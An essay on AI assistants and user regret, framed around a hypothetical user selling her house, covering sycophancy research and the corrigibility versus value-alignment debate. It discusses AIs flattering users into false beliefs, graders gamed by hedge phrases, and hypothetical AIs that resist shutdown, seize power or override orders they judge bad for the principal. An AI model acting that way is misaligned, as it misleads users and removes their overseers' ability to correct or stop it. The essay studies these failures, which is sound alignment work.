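Cora and Prince deal with the problem by talking about it. Prince tells her to stop bothering him with trivia, such as a candle she blew out and a nail she removed from the garage wall. She waits until he is free, then works out with him what she should tell him immediately, what can wait and what she should only write in her journal. They also set a date to check whether they got it right. Ana could ask her assistant to interrupt her only about things she can't undo and put everything else in a weekly summary.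 Users in Xu's focus groups similarly wanted regular reports of what the assistant had decided, why, and with what consequences.

Ana could also ask to hear less than that. OpenAI added a principle in September 2025 that models should disclose irreversible actions and prefer reversible ones, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Mowshowitz notes that the October 2026 revision let users explicitly override the principle on side effects. That seems right for people who know what they are turning off. Someone who turned off warnings in March because they were getting too many messages about groceries may not have been thinking about a house sale in June, so the assistant should probably ask once whether the instruction covers the sale too.

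### Should it make her wait?

Holding an angry email for ten minutes costs almost nothing, and the assistant can ask Ana again on Wednesday without losing the sale.

A delay helps only if the cause of the mistake wears off in the meantime. The office workers who chose unhealthy snacks while hungry might have chosen differently after lunch. If Ana is drawn to the coast because it is August, she will still feel that way on Wednesday, and if an assistant made her wait until February, she would lose the buyer.

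The assistant could offer to think through an ordinary week on the coast with Ana, much as the football fans did with the days after a big game. She could decline, and the exercise may work better than making her wait.

Another option is to let people act now and change their minds later, as many shops do with returns. That way, Ana wouldn't lose the buyer by waiting. But if she had a month to cancel the sale, she might spend it wondering whether she should, and she might be slower to grow fond of her choice, like the students who could still swap their posters. For a decision this big, the right to cancel is probably worth some doubt, if the buyer will agree to it.

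The assistant should generally offer Ana a delay and let her refuse it. The exception is a very short pause before something she can't undo, which the assistant can impose if she knew about the pause in advance and it has no downside for her.

### When should it stop complying?

Under this norm, the assistant never refuses to act merely because it expects Ana to regret the result. It may still refuse for other reasons. Both companies limit what their models will do for anyone, however clearly the person understands the consequences.

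Sharma and colleagues argue that when someone is in acute distress, keeping them safe should come before supporting their independence. If Ana's messages suggested that she was selling the house because she didn't expect to be alive in the spring, the assistant should put her safety first and address the sale later.

When the assistant refuses, it should tell Ana openly and early enough for her to ask someone else, as a human agent who resigns has to do.

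### When a warning works like an order

The norm assumes that Ana can hear "I expect you to regret this" and still say no. Some people would find that hard. Sharma and colleagues found users who told Claude "you know better than me" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. In conversations where users handed over moral judgments or personal decisions, they usually asked for a verdict and accepted it. Such users would take a forecast of regret almost as an instruction.

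This matters more because following an assistant's advice doesn't reliably make people better off. In a 2025 randomized trial that Sharma and colleagues cite, Luettgau and colleagues found that people readily took an AI's advice about their lives but saw no lasting benefit to their well-being. A warning about regret may be especially persuasive because people tend to overestimate how much regret they will feel.

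As a precaution, the assistant could ask Ana "What are you hoping for from the move?" before giving its forecast. She would then state her reasons before the forecast could influence them, and could weigh the forecast against them. The assistant could also remind her of any times when she was right and it was wrong.

A warning can also help to cause the regret it predicts. Suppose Ana has a 60% chance of regretting the move if the assistant says nothing. If it gives her a forecast, she will remember it whenever she has a bad week, so her chance of regret becomes

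0.6 + 0.2 × the forecast

If the assistant says 60%, her chance of regret rises to 72%, so the forecast is too low. The only accurate forecast is 75%, because 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.75. An assistant that aimed only for accuracy would say 75%, and saying so would raise her chance of regret by 15 percentage points.

The 0.2 is made up, and the true figure could be negative. If the assistant tells Ana that the first winter is usually the hardest, she may join a choir in October and take a bad February less personally. This is another reason to tell her what is likely to go wrong and what she could do about it, as well as how likely she is to regret her decision.

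### What people like now and regret later

The study by Sharma and colleagues, who include Anthropic researchers, is the largest look so far at what happens when people let an assistant think or act for them. They used language models to sort 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, without reading the conversations themselves. The models looked for the potential for three kinds of harm:

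- The user could come away with false beliefs, for example because Claude confirmed that strangers were spying on them.
- The user could adopt Claude's moral judgments in place of their own, for example about whether a partner is "toxic".
- The user could act against their own values, for example by sending a breakup message that Claude wrote.

When the researchers checked the main classifier against human ratings, more than 95% of its ratings were within one step on a four-step scale.

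Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software. Helping someone decide where to live is therefore closer to the higher-risk group.

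These figures measure what could have gone wrong. The researchers found signs that something had gone wrong in far fewer conversations. Users seemed to have adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations and acted against their own values in 0.018%. Both figures are probably too low, since someone who regrets a message may never go back and tell the chatbot.

In one group of about 50 cases, users had sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached to partners, relatives and people they were dating. Many immediately regretted following Claude, with comments such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". So if an assistant predicts that Ana will regret ignoring its warning, it should also give an estimate of how likely she is to regret heeding it.

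The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three harms got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, probably because many of them already regretted it. But it stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs, and most of these users never seemed to notice that the beliefs were false.

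The ratings don't prove that people like being misled. They cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. The researchers also mention that people may give high ratings because they wanted someone else to decide. But if the risky conversations had bothered people at the time, the ratings should have been lower.

Part of the explanation is probably *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter people at the expense of accuracy. Sharma and colleagues cite *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025), which looked at real conflicts between people and found that participants who dealt with a sycophantic model became less willing to make up with the other person. If Ana had fallen out with her neighbor on Sunday, a sycophantic assistant might tell her on Monday that he was impossible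 and that she was right to leave. She would enjoy hearing it, but she might lose a friend as well as her house.

### Training on the wrong day's approval

Developers often train assistants on people's ratings of their answers, and most of these ratings are given right after the conversation. Suppose 100 people ask an assistant to help sell their homes, and 80 of them would come to regret selling. A cheerful assistant congratulates them and gets 90 thumbs up. Another assistant first warns them that they may regret it and gets 70, because some people find the warning annoying. The warning persuades 16 of the 80 to stay, and they are later glad they did. Training on the immediate ratings would still favor the cheerful assistant, because nobody asks the sellers again later.

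Sharma and colleagues tested whether a *preference model*, which is trained to predict which answers people will prefer and used to score an assistant's answers, favors answers that take over a user's judgment. They wrote 360 prompts meant to elicit such answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used a preference model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to select the best. The selected answers took over the user's judgment about as often as the rest. Selecting answers with this model therefore didn't correct the problem or make it much worse, as using raw thumbs-up ratings might have.

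Developers can remove some of the flattery directly. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* records that on October 29, 2026, OpenAI changed GPT-6 to reduce overly flattering language for people who were on its Free and Go plans or hadn't signed in. The main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans stayed the same. Less flattery is welcome, but an assistant that doesn't flatter can still fail to mention that Ana is likely to be lonely.

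Sharma and colleagues suggest training on long-term outcomes. Asking people a year later would reveal the regretted messages and some of the regretted house sales, but it would miss the false beliefs that people never notice. It could also reward an assistant for frightening people into staying at home, because they would never find out what the coast would have been like and may report little regret.

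A developer could instead score the warning itself by checking whether the forecast was well calibrated, whether the person could repeat it in their own words, and whether the assistant then did what they asked. An assistant can get full marks whether Ana sells or stays, so pushing her either way would not raise its score.

Graders would have to look past the wording of the answers. Sharma and colleagues found that their automated grader sometimes graded identical advice differently because one answer added a phrase such as "but you know best". A model trained with that grader could learn to pressure people, however heavily, and then add the phrase. A better test would measure whether people turn down the advice more often when it includes the phrase.

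## Does aiming at intent still differ from aiming at values in a superhuman assistant?

An assistant that warns Ana about a lonely winter and then sells her house has intent alignment, because it is trying to do what she wants. Suppose it also knows what she cares about most and how she would rank every life open to her. An assistant with value alignment would use the same knowledge to steer her toward the best of those lives. Some researchers think the two assistants would act alike, so it would hardly matter which one developers aimed for.

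### Why the two might merge

Armstrong, who came up with the examples of the valet and the billionaire's will, argues in *The limits of corrigibility* that once an AI has worked out a person's values, corrigibility "adds little to the mix". By then, keeping the billionaire in control just means respecting his values and not leading him away from them. He asks why the AI shouldn't pursue those values directly. Armstrong would keep weaker forms of corrigibility as "training wheels" while people work out what they want AI to pursue.

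Peter McCluskey, who also writes about AI alignment, reaches a similar conclusion by imagining how people would use a corrigible AI over time. In the first year, Ana might approve every purchase. By the third, she might have told her assistant to handle the bills, and by the tenth, it might know her well enough to rarely need instructions. McCluskey thinks such an AI would probably become indistinguishable from a value-aligned one, though he calls the argument speculation. He says the two could still differ if a person's instructions didn't match their values, but he expects a capable AI to help people notice the mismatch.

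A third argument starts from the premise that an assistant has to know a good deal about what Ana cares about to understand what she means by "sell the house". One critic of instruction-following concludes that if an AI understood her values perfectly, and was motivated to do what those values imply she means, it would in effect have them too.

That last step seems wrong. A court interpreter may understand a defendant perfectly without trying to get him acquitted. To understand Ana's orders, her assistant may need to know that she loves quiet, but that doesn't mean it will look for quiet when she orders something else or gives no order.

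The merging arguments also apply only to the principal's own values. If Ana wants to hide the damp in her cellar from the buyer, learning more about her won't make her assistant care about him. One of McCluskey's critics worries that if rival governments each had a superintelligent AI that was corrigible to them, the AIs would be no more moral or peaceful than the people giving the orders.

### Say, mean and want

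Another reply to McCluskey distinguishes doing what I say, what I mean and what I want. Old stories warn against doing only what I say, such as the Greek myth in which Tithonus received eternal life but not eternal youth because nobody had thought to ask for it. An AI that does what I want is the ideal helper and never needs to be asked. A corrigible AI of the kind Harms proposes does what I mean. It works out what the person intended and warns them about bad consequences. If they still want to go ahead, it does as they ask, even if it correctly believes that they will regret it. It may suggest other tasks or ask for broader permission, but it won't go beyond its instructions.

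Ana doesn't mean what she types when she enters the wrong buyer's name, but she does mean it when she says she has decided to move. An AI that does what she wants has to decide whether she wants to move, as she says, or wants the life it predicts she would enjoy more. Even if it knew everything about her, it would still have to decide which of these counts as what she wants.

Herd's version of doing what people mean is instruction-following, which he also calls "do what I mean and check". The AI learns what people tend to mean by their words, but doesn't try to give them what they want in any deeper sense. In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024), he compares such an AI to a good employee. When asked for a report, the employee first repeats back which report they will write and when it will be ready. Even if they are quite certain that their boss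 deep down wants a vacation, they don't arrange a month of cover without asking, because the boss would probably dislike having that decided for them.

Herd thinks this approach is easier than value alignment because nobody has to settle ethics before switching the AI on. He also warns that an AI that took "follow instructions" to an extreme might kill its principal after receiving its first instruction so that nobody could interrupt it. If it cared too much about following future instructions, it might seize power to be ready for them, or resist an order to shut down. He hopes developers will find such faults while the AI is still too weak to do much damage. By 2025, when he wrote *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, he had become more confident that developers would use the approach, though less sure it would be easy.

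### "Just do the right thing"

McCluskey answered the say-mean-want reply by predicting that people would give increasingly broad instructions. He expects that, with superhuman help, what most people mean will converge with what they want, until their instruction amounts to "do what I want". Charlie Steiner, another alignment researcher, similarly asked Herd whether someone could tell an instruction-following superintelligence to "take autonomous action to do the right thing" and then leave it to do good.

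The say-mean-want reply accepts that people might do this, but says the AI would then stop being safe by default. If Ana tells her assistant, "Sell the house to the family by Friday," it has little room to act on a mistaken view of her. If she tells it, "Arrange my life so that it goes well," the same mistake can affect where she lives, whom she sees and how she spends her money, and she has nothing specific to check the result against. Developers would then face all the problems of getting her values right, which intent alignment was supposed to let them avoid.

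A broad instruction still isn't quite the same as value alignment, because Ana can take it back. Suppose she tells the assistant in January to arrange her life and in June to leave the house alone. An assistant that does what she means will obey the second instruction, while a value-aligned one may treat it as more evidence about what a good life for her would be. But Ana can only take back an instruction in time if she knows what the assistant is doing with it, and by June it may already have sold the house.

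### Monday's Max and Tuesday's Max

Harms discussed this distinction with Herd, who had described a corrigible AI as one that wants what its principal wants at all times. Harms replied with an example about himself. On Monday, he wants to be someone who will want to exercise on Tuesday. He doesn't trust an AI to rearrange his neurons to bring this about, though in the example his mistrust is unjustified. Harms thinks a corrigible AI should follow his instructions and leave his brain alone. An AI that aimed at what he wants might change his brain so that he wants to exercise on Tuesday, because on Monday he wanted to have that desire.

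Herd said that he would both want and not want such a change, so the AI should ask. Harms answered that a person can be confused about what they want without the AI being confused too. If an order is just strong evidence of what someone wants, a diary entry is also evidence, and an AI that could read their innermost desires would have better evidence than either. If it was confident that it knew better, it wouldn't stop when told to, which is the problem of fully updated deference. Herd accepted that an AI could in principle ignore what he said if it was right about what he wanted, but he worried that it might decide he would rather live in a simulation where everyone celebrates him as a hero.

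*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) describes an AI that sometimes acts without waiting for orders. In one example, it notices an open refrigerator, shuts the door and tells its principal. If the principal wanted the food warm, they can warm it later, but food left in an open refrigerator may spoil for good. The AI shuts the door to keep the principal's options open, and would do the same if it had no idea what they liked to eat.

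In another of their examples, the principal orders an AI to throw away everything in the pantry, but it gives the unexpired cans to a food bank. Potham and Harms count this as a failure of corrigibility because the AI was pursuing something other than the principal's control. They say the same about an AI that refuses to write a pamphlet denying the Holocaust. They want technical limits on some harmful actions, whatever the principal orders, but those limits would have to come from outside the AI's one goal. According to a summary of an interview by Wilbin, Harms calls his own agenda "extremely dangerous".

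### The queen's dinner

Harms also tried to write a formula that would stop an AI from acting on its best guess about its principal's values. His example is a queen, Alice, who values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50, on a scale from −100 to 100. She orders her favorite 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. Her servants bring what she ordered 70% of the time and each of the other dishes 15% of the time. Her dinners are then worth 44.5 on average. If her orders came from randomly chosen tastes, her dinners would be worth 13.3 on average, which is the average value of the three dishes. Harms defines Alice's power over her dinner as the difference, about 31. If the servants always brought what she ordered, her power would be about 57.

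If the servants ignore her orders and read her favorite dish from her body language, she gets pizza every night, but her power falls to zero because her orders no longer make a difference. To get this result, the formula calculates the first average as if her body language revealed randomly chosen tastes unrelated to her order, so only her orders can get her what she wants.

For an AI, Harms averages this power over a broad range of values that a person might have, giving more weight to simpler ones, instead of using the AI's estimate of what this person values. Suppose one possible Ana wants the coast and another wants to stay, and each gets +10 for ending up where she wants and −10 otherwise. The formula weighs them equally, even if the assistant is 99% sure that the real Ana wants to stay. An assistant that follows her orders earns 10 when they express her own values and an average of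 0 when they express random ones, and its score is the difference, 10. An assistant that ignores her orders and acts on its own estimate of her values scores 0, because her orders don't affect the outcome. Both scores would stay the same if the assistant became surer about what Ana wants.

Harms had warned that the formula was surely wrong, and in November 2025 he explained that maximizing it could lead an AI to ruin the universe. Suppose an assistant obeys Ana when her order and her inner wishes differ, but causes a disaster worth −100 when they match. They match half the time in the first average, which is therefore (−100 + 10) / 2 = −45. They always match in the second, because the formula draws both from the same random values, so that average is −100. The assistant's score is −45 − (−100) = 55, higher than the obedient assistant's 10. People's real orders usually match their wishes,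 so this assistant would usually cause the disaster.

Dropping the subtraction would fix this example, but Harms thinks the AI might then gather power whenever an order was unclear, since power would serve most possible values. He also admits that the part of his formula meant to prevent manipulation is too crude. It penalizes the AI for moving a person's values away from what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. That could discourage it from discussing the history of philosophy with the person, or from protecting them against someone else's manipulation.

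*0. CAST*, Harms's overview of the proposal, now includes an edit saying that the formula "failed catastrophically". Harms still thinks developers should aim for corrigibility if they insist on building very powerful AI. But he has become more doubtful that a nearly corrigible AI would be easy to improve, since closing a small gap in behavior might require an entirely different design.

His failure shows how hard it is to turn the difference between doing what Ana wants and letting her orders decide into a goal that a superhuman AI could safely maximize. It doesn't show that the two are the same, since the mind-reading servants are easy enough to tell from the obedient ones. Narrower definitions may be more practical. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define a property called shutdown instructability and prove that it implies appropriate shutdown behavior, preserves human autonomy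 and avoids harm to the user.

### The wish to stay in control

Christiano takes a middle position in *Corrigibility* (2017). He wants an AI to act on its principal's short-term preferences, which usually include staying in control of the AI. When Ana presses the off button, the AI turns off because she prefers it to. It doesn't first have to work out whether her doing so is good evidence that the AI has made a mistake.

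On this view, learning more about Ana makes the AI more certain that she wants to be in charge. Christiano thinks even a rough model of people is enough to predict that they want a robot to turn off when they press the off button and don't want it to lie to them. He contrasts this with an AI that shares someone's long-term values and accepts correction only because that serves those values. If that AI were slightly wrong about the values, it and the person could become adversaries. An AI that knows it understands Ana's preferences only roughly can still see that she would like its understanding to improve, so it should help her correct it.

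In the comments on *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Wei Dai asked Christiano why aiming at intent doesn't "just collapse into value learning". Christiano distinguished between an AI asking what behavior would be best according to a set of values V and an AI asking what it should do, given that V is its best guess about the user's values. Only the second AI is reminded that V is supposed to describe a real person, who might tell it something new. If its plan includes a step like making sure "this meddlesome human" can't stop it, it should notice that the step is bad.

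In a superhuman assistant, the first of these safeguards weakens as the assistant has less left to learn about Ana. The second doesn't weaken as long as the assistant rejects plans to stop her from interfering, however sure it is about V. But it is then following a rule about who gets to decide, which doesn't come from its knowledge of her values.

Harms objects that the wish for control is only one preference among many. Someone who asks a robot for coffee mostly wants coffee, and would prefer a cure for cancer to either coffee or an obedient robot. A robot that served their preferences would therefore ignore the order and work on the cure. Most people would forgive that, but the same reasoning would let the robot ignore an order to stop whenever it expected to deliver something the person wanted more than control.

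### What if she would rather be overruled?

Suppose Ana orders the sale, but the assistant predicts that she would, on balance, prefer to be overruled. If she thought it over for a year with all the facts, she would say, "You should have stopped me."

Wei Dai pressed Christiano on a case like this. An AI that serves the preferences people would have on reflection might conclude that they would want it to keep running, and then resist when they tried to shut it down. Christiano accepted that people might, on reflection, prefer an AI that isn't corrigible. He thought that a well-calibrated AI that understood people well enough would be right on average when it decided not to be corrigible. But he added that people may want to enforce corrigibility in all cases anyway, for robustness.

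If people enforce Ana's control in all cases, the assistant stops when she tells it to, even if it expects her to wish later that it hadn't. That goes beyond treating her wish for control as one of her wishes, and brings Christiano's view much closer to Harms's. Without enforcement, her control lasts only as long as the assistant predicts that she would want it. Groll's distinction applies here too, because a wish that the assistant weighs against others can't settle the matter by itself.

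The assistant can often ask Ana. If it says, "Would you like me to stop you from selling?" and she says yes, it has her permission to let the offer lapse. The theory matters when she says no and the assistant still believes that a more reflective Ana would say yes. It then has to decide how long this imaginary Ana reflects and what she reads. Christiano acknowledges that any process of reflection could fail to capture what a person really prefers. For example, it could produce someone selfish whose values oppose the person's present ones.

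Sometimes every sensible way of working out what a person would want on reflection gives the same answer. Suppose Ana, furious after a phone call with her brother, orders the assistant to delete every photograph of their late mother. She will clearly want them tomorrow. The assistant can pause briefly and ask again because she is too upset to think straight, which is ordinary soft paternalism. If she calmly gives the same order next week, understanding that nobody can restore the photographs, her answer is much harder to dismiss. Anyone who wants the assistant to do what she means has to accept that she may regret the deletion for the rest of her life.

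### Four assistants who know the same things

Suppose Ana gives the same order to four assistants that all know the same things about her, including how she will react and what would be good for her. The first does what the order literally says, and the second does what she meant. The third does what it predicts she will approve of afterwards, and the fourth does what it predicts will be best for her.

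| Test | Serves the order | Serves the meaning | Serves predicted approval | Serves predicted interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Settled choice:** Ana has heard the forecast and still says "sell" | Sells | Sells | Sells, unless she will later be gladder that it didn't | Lets the offer lapse if selling is worse for her overall |
| **Order to stop:** halfway through buying a house, she says "stop" | Stops | Stops, and asks what to do about anything half-finished | Carries on if she will thank it later | Carries on if that is better for her |
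| **No instruction:** a house she would love comes up for sale | Does nothing | Tells her about it | Bids if she will be delighted | Bids if it would be good for her |
| **A wish it caused:** it has talked her into staying | Follows her new order | Follows her new order, and tells her how it may have swayed her | Counts her new approval as success | Keeps the change if it is good for her |
| **Wrong model:** all four wrongly think she hates being alone | Obeys as before | Gives a bad warning, then obeys | Books visitors, and expects her to come round | Books visitors, and may dismiss her complaints as a mistake |

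In the first three tests, all four assistants have the same accurate forecasts. They act differently because each treats something different as decisive, so no further fact about Ana would make them agree. If the chance that she will regret selling rose from 80% to 99%, the assistant that serves her meaning would give a stronger warning and still sell. The one that serves her interest would become more likely to stop her. When her order conflicts with her interests, better knowledge can therefore make these two assistants more likely to act differently, contrary to the merging arguments.

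Much of the time, there is no such conflict. If Ana asks for a quiet hotel near the station, all four assistants will probably book the same room. McCluskey may be right that people with good advice would give fewer and fewer orders that go against their interests. The assistants would then act alike in more cases, though they would still differ if Ana insisted on something bad for her.

All four assistants have a problem when they caused the wish they are serving, because even the one that serves her meaning will carry out an order that it talked her into. The first two can sway her by accident, but only the last two have a reason to change her mind. The one that serves her approval could gain by making her easier to please, and the one that serves her interest might talk her out of a harmless ambition because she would be better off without it.

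In the last test, the assistants' knowledge is wrong, but how much harm this does depends on how they act on it. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that safe instruction-following leaves much more room for error than pursuing long-term goals that an AI will optimize very hard. Ana can ignore one bad warning about being alone, but if the assistant keeps filling her house with guests, she needs to be able to make it stop.

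If Ana cared more about having the final say than about anything else, serving her interest would mean selling when she said "sell" and stopping when she said "stop". The last assistant and the second would then behave the same way in the first two tests, provided the one serving her interest knew this about her. But if it wrongly concluded that she didn't much mind who decided, it would have no reason to stop when she told it to, and she would have no way to correct its mistake.
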